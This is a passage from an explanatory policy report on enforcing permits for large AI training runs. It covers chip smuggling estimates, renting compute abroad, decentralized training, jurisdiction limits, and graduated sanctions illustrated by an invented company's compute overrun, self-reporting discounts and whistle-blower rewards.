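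The cases also take years. The Earthmade shipments allegedly began in 2023, three years before the arrest, and the Super Micro broker will not be sentenced until September 2027. Judges may impose far less than the maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day for a man who conspired to export AI chips to China.

### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

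Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. Some estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the smuggled chips' total speed. The table includes an estimate that Epoch AI cites for comparison, by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology.

| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
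| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate combines two calculations. The first adds up reported cases of diverted or missing chips, reduces the total to allow for false allegations, and increases it to allow for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably sells. Their central results were 530,000 and 700,000 chips.

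The first calculation depends heavily on the detection rate. Each known chip represents four smuggled chips if a quarter of smuggling is detected, but only 1.25 if 80% is detected. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible. The calculation also depends on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which make up almost 90% of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known cases. The allegations in both are still largely unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

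The similar results are only weak confirmation, because the estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method for its second calculation. If the journalists who interviewed Chinese sellers found an unusually active part of the market, all the estimates could be too high.

### Buying a chip unlawfully and renting one abroad

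These estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. A Chinese company could also rent chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies had been able to do this before the November rule. The two routes call for different enforcement:

| | Chip smuggled into China | Chip rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before 19 November 2026 | Illegal without a licence | Generally lawful |
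| Since then | Illegal without a licence | Supplier or data centre needs a licence above the limit |
| Who can cut off access | In practice, only people in China | The data centre, its suppliers or the host country |

Renting chips abroad may be almost as important as smuggling them. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Renting also makes accusations of smuggling harder to judge. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted that four Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips lawfully.

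The law was less clear than the table suggests. Holland & Knight point out that the Bureau now says its older rules already covered exports to a data centre if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the centre's computing power remotely. Companies that understood the rules differently are supposed to report themselves. The new rule also exempts chips used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users. To check this, officials would have to know what the chips are computing, and a compute permit agency would have the same problem.

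American companies can also be a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies based in the US that had obtained advanced chips. Some then leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

### Why a training run is harder to hide than a mine

Mining is about the easiest kind of large-scale computing to hide, because each machine works independently and needs only a modest internet connection. A miner with ten machines in an apartment earns about ten times as much as with one, and if the police take five of them, the miner can keep earning from the other five.

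Training a large model does not divide up this way. Ten chips in an apartment would need almost 800 years to supply the 2.9 million chip-days of the example run. Black-market sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, which would need at least 26 years. The largest single order a seller mentioned was for 2,000 chips, which would need about four years.

The sites differ just as much in size. A farm with 40 machines uses about 130 kilowatts, based on the average power of the machines Iran seized. The example site draws 42 megawatts, more than 300 times as much, and has to be in one place or a few well-connected ones. It also needs about $138 million in rent and engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and any of those engineers might report it. Iran's failure to find machines in apartments is therefore weak evidence that a regulator would miss a frontier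 training run.

The export cases are a closer match because they involve the same chips, and they are less reassuring. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations each involve tens of thousands of chips, enough for the example run if they ended up together. Large diversions attracted attention because few companies can plausibly order that many chips, but much of the equipment had allegedly gone by then. Nvidia says it gives no support or repairs for restricted chips, which makes a large smuggled cluster harder to run, but still possible.

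A domestic permit agency would still have an advantage over export officials. A smuggler has to deceive people only until the chip crosses the border, and Epoch AI notes that selling it inside China is legal. A developer training without a permit at home would have to hide the training for all 96 days, while officials could question its staff and search the building.

### Which lessons carry over to compute permits?

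Iran made legal cryptocurrency mining more expensive than illegal mining, and most miners broke the law. A compute permit would create a similar problem if applying delayed a developer by six months while rivals who never applied went unpunished. Regulators could reduce this problem by deciding quickly and by giving permit holders benefits such as easier access to new chips.

Miners vanished from the Chinese figures within weeks of the ban, partly because they changed what the pools could see. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating a drop in reported activity as compliance. If an AI permit law took effect and cloud companies reported hardly any large unpermitted runs, developers might have stopped, or they might have split their work between accounts or moved to companies that do not report. The regulator would need a second source of evidence that developers cannot easily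 influence, such as electricity records.

Developers could also move abroad, as China's miners did, and could rent chips there instead of shipping their own. But few places have 30,000 suitable chips to spare, and most of those chips come from the same few suppliers. The United States therefore has more influence over where a developer could go than China had over its miners.

The three cases are less useful for judging how strict enforcement of compute permits would have to be. Iran and Kazakhstan wanted to save electricity, and shutting down 80% of illegal mining would have achieved most of that goal. American chip controls are also useful even if they only slow China down. A permit system meant to prevent catastrophes could stop four out of five dangerous training runs and still fail, because the remaining run could cause a catastrophe.

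## What can a regulator still enforce when it cannot reach the machines?

A regulator that cannot enter a data centre may still be able to reach the developer's bank accounts, managers, customers or suppliers. Its reach depends more on where the developer keeps its assets and sells its products than on where the chips are. The table compares four developers that could each do the example run of 10^26 FLOP.

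| What the regulator can reach | Domestic firm with its own data centre | Domestic firm renting chips abroad | Foreign firm selling into the country | Actor with no assets or customers there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | Local assets and payments from local customers | No |
| Managers | Yes | Yes, if they live in the country | Local staff, and others if they visit | Rarely, through extradition |
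| Customers and market access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing to cut off |
| Suppliers | Power company, chip seller | Cloud company, if it does business in the country | Cloud company, if it does business in the country | Only through export controls |
| Permits | Training and deployment | Training and deployment | Deployment | None that it wants |
| Tool with the most force | Stop order backed by a court | Order to the company; loss of its permits | Exclusion from the market | Cutting off new chips; help from the actor's own government |

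A regulator may lack the legal power or the engineers to switch off a domestic firm's machines itself, but it hardly needs to, because the company's money is in local banks and a judge can jail managers who defy an injunction.

If an American developer rents 30,000 chips in Malaysia, American inspectors need Malaysia's consent to visit the site. The developer's managers in California must still obey a US order, and they can stop the run remotely. The US government can probably give orders to the cloud company too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all five have their headquarters in the United States. Few other governments have authority over so many potential suppliers.

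A regulator's strongest threat against a foreign firm is to close the market to it. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can order it to withdraw the model. How well this threat works depends on the size of the market. On the same assumptions as before, a two-year exclusion deters the developer of the example run only if it expects to lose more than $1 billion in profit from that market, or $500 million a year. The United States and the EU can threaten losses on this scale. A small country usually can't, and excluding the developer would also deny its own businesses access to the model.

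A permit law has almost no force against a group abroad that sells nothing in the country. Criminal charges may stop its members from travelling, and export controls may limit its supply of new chips. If it already has enough chips, only its own government can stop the training run.

### When can a law cover conduct abroad?

Lawyers distinguish the power to make rules about conduct from the power to enforce them. International law lets a country make rules for its own territory, for its citizens and companies abroad, and in many cases for foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. Congress could therefore require an American company to get a permit for a training run in Malaysia.

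A permit law would have to state clearly that it covers training abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless the text shows otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court applied to securities fraud in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A permit law that only barred training a large model without permission might not cover a training run in Malaysia. The law would also need to mention foreign subsidiaries, because a subsidiary in Singapore is legally a Singaporean company even if its American parent makes all its decisions.

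A regulator's power to enforce mostly stops at the border. Officials can't seize a server or search an office in another country without that country's permission. Courts also generally refuse to collect fines for a foreign government because they regard a fine as an exercise of that government's public power, though they will often help a foreign company recover an unpaid bill. Most American states have laws on recognising foreign money judgments that expressly exclude fines and penalties.

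One example is Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search service from photographs on the internet. The French data-protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. The Dutch authority then said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which could matter to a director who wants to visit Europe.

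### Can a developer spread a run over several sites?

Even where the law applies to the developer, a permit system may not work if large training runs no longer need large sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections.

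A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model separately for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the same updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, they need about one five-hundredth of the bandwidth, and the model is only slightly worse.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between one company linking its own data centres and many owners pooling their chips over the internet. Linking one company's data centres already works well. NVIDIA reports that it trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible version of DiLoCo developed by Google researchers.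 According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the researchers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over ordinary internet links, and on standard tests the model matched one trained at a single site.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger run as feasible. It would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Each of the dozen sites would draw more than 800 megawatts, so it would be easy to find.

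A company that trains this way still has managers and a bank account, so a regulator can enforce a permit law against it. But the law would have to count the compute at all the sites together. If a developer divided the example run equally among four countries, each would host only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Closing one of the four sites would slow the run by about a quarter but not stop it. In Google's system, a data centre that fails loses only its own work since the last exchange, and the others keep training. A stop order therefore has to apply to the company, wherever its chips are.

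### How large are training runs over the internet?

Pooled training is a harder problem for a regulator, because no single company owns the chips. So far these runs have been small. The largest known is the one that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. By the rule of thumb in the first section, this took

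6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table compares it with other pooled runs and with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Developers don't always publish such figures, so there may be larger runs.

| Run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
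| Pluralis-8B | May and June 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/16,000 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 1/760,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

The figure for Pluralis-8B comes from *Agora* (2026), which describes a 40-day run that the organisers began on their own machines and later opened to the public. Orion-100B has the most parameters of the pooled models, but Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that his company stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. The run had processed only 1.1 billion tokens by then, so it tested whether the system worked but did not produce a finished model.

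Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of the compute needed to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations and 1/20 of that needed to reach the EU's. The model scored 67.1% on a widely used test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is an achievement for a group of strangers, but the leading companies had moved far ahead by the time Covenant-72B came out.

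In late 2025 Epoch AI calculated that pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest company runs. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. At 20-fold growth, the largest pooled run should have reached about 10^25 FLOP by late 2026, but none of that size appears to have been published. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a later model, with only 10 billion parameters, from the part of the Bittensor network that had hosted Covenant-72B. This suggests that growth has slowed, though one year is a short period.

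A pooled project could still become much larger. The biggest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins on its members' computers. Epoch AI estimates that a network with its peak speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to cross the EU threshold but only a fifth of 10^26. Dividing the training would also make the model worse than one trained in one place with the same compute. With DiLoCo, dividing training among eight groups of chips reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute for the same result. Epoch AI thinks pooled projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

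Pooled runs also depend on people and companies that a government can find. Covenant-72B had named organisers, and its participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz says rent for about $50 an hour in total. Orion-100B divided the model among the participants, so each needed only one older chip at about $1.25 an hour. If that approach works for complete training runs, many more people could take part, and regulators would find them harder to identify.

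*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents this as a direct challenge to governing AI through compute. The critic Milton Mueller goes further, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. This objection is strong against a permit for small models, but much weaker against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which nobody is known to have approached without a large company's resources. It will become stronger if capable models come to need far less compute.

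### What if the same capability needs less compute each year?

If the training compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP

to match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Time | Threefold yearly gains | Sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
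| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, a developer could match the example run in the same 96 days with about 3,300 chips if gains are threefold a year, or about 830 if they are sixfold. The larger site would draw roughly 5 megawatts and the smaller about 1 megawatt, both below the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches worked reliably. Renting the chips would cost about $15 million or $4 million, compared with $138 million now. After three years of sixfold gains, matching the run would take about as much compute as Covenant-72B used.

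The true rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months puts the figure after two years between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws, may fall faster or slower. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which may let followers catch up faster than these estimates suggest.

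Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a compute threshold remains useful as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), but it also lets each developer get more performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore usually still reach new capabilities first. A permit requirement for very large training runs would cover the first company to build a dangerous model, even if it missed those that copied the result two years later.

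Governments could use those two years to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the first model found. They could also lower the threshold. With threefold gains each year, it would have to fall from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years to keep covering the same capability. The regulator would then have to check many more companies, including some that pose little risk.

The lead also shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Once a model can do a task almost perfectly, more compute adds little, and smaller developers catch up. If a model needs only a certain level of skill to help someone make a weapon, a leader's better model doesn't make the copies any safer. Pilz and colleagues warn that defence may be especially difficult in biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage even against a defender with a better model.

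### Does a training threshold count compute used afterwards?

A model can also become more useful without further training. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, many models have worked through a problem at length before answering, and they generally do better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could also run hundreds of small models on one task. A threshold based on training compute alone doesn't count any of the computing done after training.

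Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving users. If half of those chips ran at the speed assumed in the example, they would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. It would probably take longer, because chips that serve users tend to work less efficiently.

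A law could count this compute too, but then a harmless chatbot would cross the threshold by becoming popular. The trillion-parameter model in the first section uses about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it produces, so it would reach 10^26 after 50 trillion tokens, whatever it was used for. The compute spent on one task would be a better guide to what the model can do, but usually only the developer can measure it. A deployment permit could require the developer to report any large increase in compute per task and repeat its safety tests.

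The end of training is also becoming harder to define. The run with 16 trillion tokens used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If later reinforcement learning makes up 10% of the total, the total rises to about 1.07 × 10^26, and whether the developer needs a permit depends on whether the law counts that stage, as New York's definition does. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as compute used to generate training data, work repeated after a failed run, and models that keep learning after release. A regulator can decide each case, but different states may decide differently, and developers have an incentive to design their training around the rules.

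### Why can't a regulator recall a published model?

A trained model is a file of parameters, called weights. Anyone who has a copy can run it on suitable chips without contacting the developer, so revoking the developer's permit has no effect on the copies.

At two bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up about 144 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Its developers published it under the Apache licence, which permanently allows anyone to use, change and share it. A single machine of the kind used in training could run it. If a government decided that the model was dangerous, it could order the organisers to remove their copy and stop issuing updates. It could also make domestic websites delete the file and forbid domestic companies from offering the model as a service. This would reduce casual use, but people could keep private copies and download new ones from foreign websites.

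A developer that provides access only through its own service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, can keep moderating what users do. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens the threat of market exclusion. A foreign developer that gives its weights away loses no sales in a country that bans its model, and people there can still download it. The regulator therefore has to act before release. A deployment permit could allow a hosted service first and publication only after several months without serious problems. A thief could also publish the weights, so a training permit needs security conditions too.

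### Should the law regulate the company instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large AI developers as organisations, whatever models they train. Their sample text would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what the law should require, which could be as light as regular public reports or as strict as the licensing and constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

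They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. A new drug hardly changes after it ships, so it makes sense to approve the product, but a bank's failure to manage its risks can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. An AI company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or use a model internally to make money on the financial markets. A permit for one training run might not deal with either risk, while a rule for the company could.

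The main advantage for enforcement is that the regulator would no longer have to prove how many operations went into a model or whether an altered model counts as new. It could require the company to report every important new capability, whether it came from training, longer thinking time or a combination of models. A company that spends more than $1 billion on AI also has accounts, contracts and payrolls that an auditor can examine.

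A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that few enough firms work at the frontier for this to be obvious. They are more worried about dangerous models from smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer. After two years of sixfold efficiency gains, a run costing $4 million, far below a $1 billion spending limit, could match today's 10^26 FLOP model. The limit would also miss a pooled project in which no participant spends much.

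A company-based law would not help much when the chips are abroad either. It applies to a domestic firm wherever its chips are, but so does a well-written permit law. An actor with no assets or customers in the country can ignore both.

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that compute is still the earliest sign a regulator can measure. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and a company's accounts may not show its spending until months later. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once from the start, which a cloud company can see on the first day. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest compute users can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

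The law can also combine compute and spending thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP could bring all of a company's risky activities under regulation, or that regulation could apply only to companies that both train a large model and spend heavily. A compute trigger would at least cover a start-up that spent only $138 million on the example run and so fell below a $1 billion spending threshold. New York's registration rule already combines the compute threshold with a minimum revenue.

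## How should the tools be combined, and what are the objections?

A permit agency that can warn, fine, suspend and revoke has to decide which of these to use first. In 1992 the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite advised regulators to begin with the mildest step that might work and get tougher only if the firm does not cooperate. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, criticise parts of this advice but say governments all over the world follow it.

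### From a warning to revocation

In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite draws the steps as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the base, because most cases should end there. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. The regulator moves up when the firm resists and eases off when the firm starts to obey.

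The argument for this order is that a regulator rarely knows what sort of company it is dealing with. A company that cares only about profit will exploit a regulator that never punishes, while one that meant to obey will resent being punished for every slip, and may start hiding its mistakes. Punishment also costs more than persuasion. A regulator that starts gently and responds to what the company does next can handle both kinds without having to guess.

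Braithwaite expects the enforcement steps to differ between industries. For AI training, suspension should come before prosecution, since a criminal case can easily last longer than the run.

The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is extreme may never use it. Braithwaite's example is a broadcasting regulator that can only take a television station off the air. Viewers and politicians would not accept this for a minor offence, so the station can ignore the threat. Suppose losing its permits would cost an AI developer $4 billion, but the developer sees only a 1% chance that the agency would take them away over a modest overrun. The expected cost is $40 million. A $300 million fine that the agency has a 50% chance of imposing has an expected cost of $150 million, so the smaller sanction deters more.

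Extreme powers may still be useful even if regulators rarely use them. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues identified a group of agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. One was the central bank, which could take over other banks. Braithwaite suggests that such powers make gentle persuasion more effective, but the study could not measure which agencies achieved their goals.

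*Designing safer health care through responsive regulation* (Healy and Braithwaite, 2006) cites a study of 410 chief executives of small health care organisations. The study found that regulators who were always "tolerant and understanding" increased non-compliance, which supports getting tougher when persuasion fails. But the severity of the sanctions that executives expected did not predict whether they complied, which is a reason not to rely on a single severe penalty as the last resort.

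Baldwin and Black object that a regulator may not be able to escalate step by step when the risk is catastrophic. A permit law should therefore let the agency skip steps in an emergency. It should also let the agency start with a stop order against a company that never applied for a permit, because a letter asking it to comply would mainly give it time to finish.

### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkfield has a permit to train a model with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It rents 60,000 chips, twice as many as in the example run, so it reaches its limit on day 97. The law gives it three days to report an overrun. The run is still going on day 126, when Larkfield first admits that it has used 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 30% more than its permit allows.

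| Day | Evidence | Decision | Deadline | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | Larkfield's report; a cloud bill for about 7.5 million chip-days | Warning to save the model and stop | End of day 129 | Explain or dispute the count before the deadline |
| 130 | Proof that Larkfield received the warning; network traffic typical of training | Notice of a fine of $10 million a day, counted from day 97 | End of day 135 to stop and answer | Written reply with its own job logs |
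| 136 | New measurements showing that training continues | Suspension of the permit; order to the cloud company to end the job | Immediate | Hearing within 10 days, while the suspension stays in force |
| 150 | Subpoenaed logs showing that Larkfield restarted from a saved copy at another cloud company | Notice of revocation and a two-year bar on applications | 30 days to prepare a defence | Hearing before officials who did not investigate the case, then an appeal |

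The agency begins with a warning because Larkfield admitted the overrun and nothing suggests that the model is dangerous. Larkfield may also be able to show that a quarter of the operations went into a different model that needed no permit. The total would then fall to 1.95 × 10^26, and there would be no overrun.

After the warning, Larkfield can no longer claim an innocent mistake. By the end of day 135 the run has reached 2.8 × 10^26, and the proposed fine has grown to $390 million. In the United States the agency might have to ask a court to impose that fine, so the suspension should not wait for the fine. The warning could also serve as the written notice that American law normally requires before a suspension.

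If the agency had allowed 30 days after the warning and another 30 after the notice of the fine, Larkfield could have added a further 62% of the permitted amount.

Healy and Braithwaite want regulators to show a firm how it can return to milder sanctions each time they impose a tougher one. If Larkfield had stopped on day 129, the agency could have settled for a smaller fine and considered an application to finish the run. After the suspension, the agency might ease its sanctions in return for an independent count of the operations and a full set of safety tests.

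If Larkfield had reported on day 126 that thieves were copying the model, or that the model could now plan an attack on a power grid, the agency should have skipped the first two steps, suspended the permit that day and heard the company's reply afterwards.

### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

Larkfield might have reported the overrun on time if doing so had meant a smaller fine. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers such a reduction. If a company finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. A company that meets every condition except the regular checks gets 75% off that part. Larkfield waited 29 days, so it would have received no reduction.

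The size of the discount matters. Let R be the reduced fine for a company that reports itself, with p, F and G standing for the chance of enforcement, the full fine and the gain, as before. The company does better by reporting if

R < p × F,

but the violation itself still pays unless

R > G.

If the gain (G) is $500 million, the chance of being fined (p) is 50% and the full fine (F) is $1.2 billion, the reduced fine has to be between $500 million and $600 million, a discount of 50% to 58%. A suitable figure exists only if p × F is larger than G. An ordinary fine has to meet the same condition, so offering a discount doesn't fix a system whose fines are too low.

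Forgiving the whole fine would let a company break the rule, confess and keep the profit. The environmental agency avoids this by reserving the right to recover whatever the company gained.

### Rewards and protection for whistle-blowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-documented reward scheme for employees who report violations. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million share between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025. The total depends heavily on a few large cases. The year before, it was over $255 million for 47 people, according to National Law Review.

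Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested whether these rewards prevent fraud. When the federal scheme began in 2011, some American states already paid people who exposed accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. Berger and Lee compared these companies with others that now faced the threat of paid informants for the first time. They estimated that the likelihood of fraud fell by 12% to 22%, according to Radical Compliance's *Study*.

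This is good evidence that rewards change what managers do, although the measure was an estimated risk of fraud and hidden frauds can't be counted. The effect may also take time. *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Lee's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes earlier work on the state laws in which companies took two to three years to respond.

An AI agency could not copy the scheme unchanged, because it would reward people for reporting late. If Larkfield paid the $390 million, an engineer who had reported it might receive between $39 million and $117 million. If she reported the overrun on the first day and the agency stopped it at once, there would be almost no fine to share. With a daily fine, her reward would grow by $1 million to $3 million for every day she kept quiet. The SEC cuts awards for delay, as it did in eight cases in 2025. A permit law could also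 pay a fixed sum from a public fund for a tip that stops a run early.

Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, of which roughly 12,000 came from two people. An AI agency would need staff to sort tips quickly, because a true one might concern a training run with only weeks left.

Whistleblowers who are paid for reporting still need legal protection against retaliation. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose work involves managing serious safety incidents. A permit law should cover anyone who sees a violation, including contractors, and override confidentiality agreements that would stop them from telling the agency.

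### A named manager and an independent appeal

The senior manager who signs the compute limit before a run could also have to certify the actual total every month. This manager should have the power to stop the run, or the company will pick a junior employee to take the blame. The law could punish a manager who knowingly signs a false total or fails to act on a known overrun. It should also forbid the company from paying the manager's fine.

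Since 2002, a similar American rule has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove what the manager knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under the rule, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. A permit law could make a manager's knowledge easier to prove by requiring the engineers who count the operations to report directly to the manager who signs.

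Managers and companies facing penalties like these need a fair chance to challenge mistakes. The people who investigate a case should not also decide the appeal, as they could at a hearing under the FRONTIER Act. Appeals should also be quick. At $2 per chip per hour, Larkfield's idle chips cost $2.9 million a day, so a 10-day appeal would cost an innocent company $29 million and a 90-day appeal about $260 million. A small standing panel of judges and engineers could hear such cases within days, because its members would already know the technical basics.

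### Staff, money and technical skill

These tools work only if the agency can count operations and recognise a false log. Smith warns that most machine learning expertise is in companies and universities, and wants the agency to employ engineers and have enough computing power to run its own experiments. Contractors could help at first, though many will also want work from the developers.

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, points out that the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid are expensive for the state. A developer that expects the agency to run out of money halfway through a lawsuit will not take its warnings seriously. The agency could charge for permits. A 1% fee on the $138 million example run would raise about $1.4 million, so 50 such permits a year would raise $69 million, more than the $55 million the Bureau of Industry and Security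 had for enforcing all American export controls.

Budgets can also fall after a law passes. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that the SEC's staff has shrunk by 18% since 2024, to roughly 4,000. Fees paid into a protected fund would make an AI agency less vulnerable to such cuts.

An agency also needs a way to estimate how many violations it misses. Baldwin and Black describe English fisheries inspectors who could check only a very small share of boats and landings. Because nobody could estimate how many violations they missed, the inspectors could not tell whether their methods worked. An AI agency could inspect some large computing sites at random, including ones it has no reason to suspect. If it checked 20 out of 100 sites and found one unpermitted run, it might guess there were about five in total. This estimate would be very rough,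 but the agency could not make one by inspecting only suspicious sites.

### Objections to any permit system

Officials who can refuse permits can also use that power to punish enemies. Justin Haskins, in The Blaze's *Bern notice*, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but fears that officials would use a federal AI agency to restrict lawful activity or favour politically connected companies. He was writing about the Sanders-Casar plan before its sponsors introduced the bill. The Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how much discretion officials can have even without a permit law.

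A good law can limit that discretion. Whether a company used more operations than its permit allows is a factual question, which leaves officials much less room for favouritism than whether a model is "dangerous". Published reasons and a quick appeal would help in both cases. Under any requirement to wait for permission, an official can also hurt a company by leaving its application unanswered, so the law could let an applicant go to the appeal panel as soon as the agency misses its deadline.

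Haskins would prefer to leave more power with the states, so that one mistake or abuse does not affect the whole country. He admits that 50 sets of rules could be a serious problem for developers. Training permits raise another problem, because a company could train a model in the state with the weakest rules and then sell it everywhere.

Haskins also worries that the industry could capture the agency, so that officials serve the companies they are supposed to control. He thinks this would do more damage in a single federal agency than in one state. Any regulator can be captured, but the industry's leaders have especially strong reasons to seek capture under a permit system, because a friendly agency could keep their competitors out.

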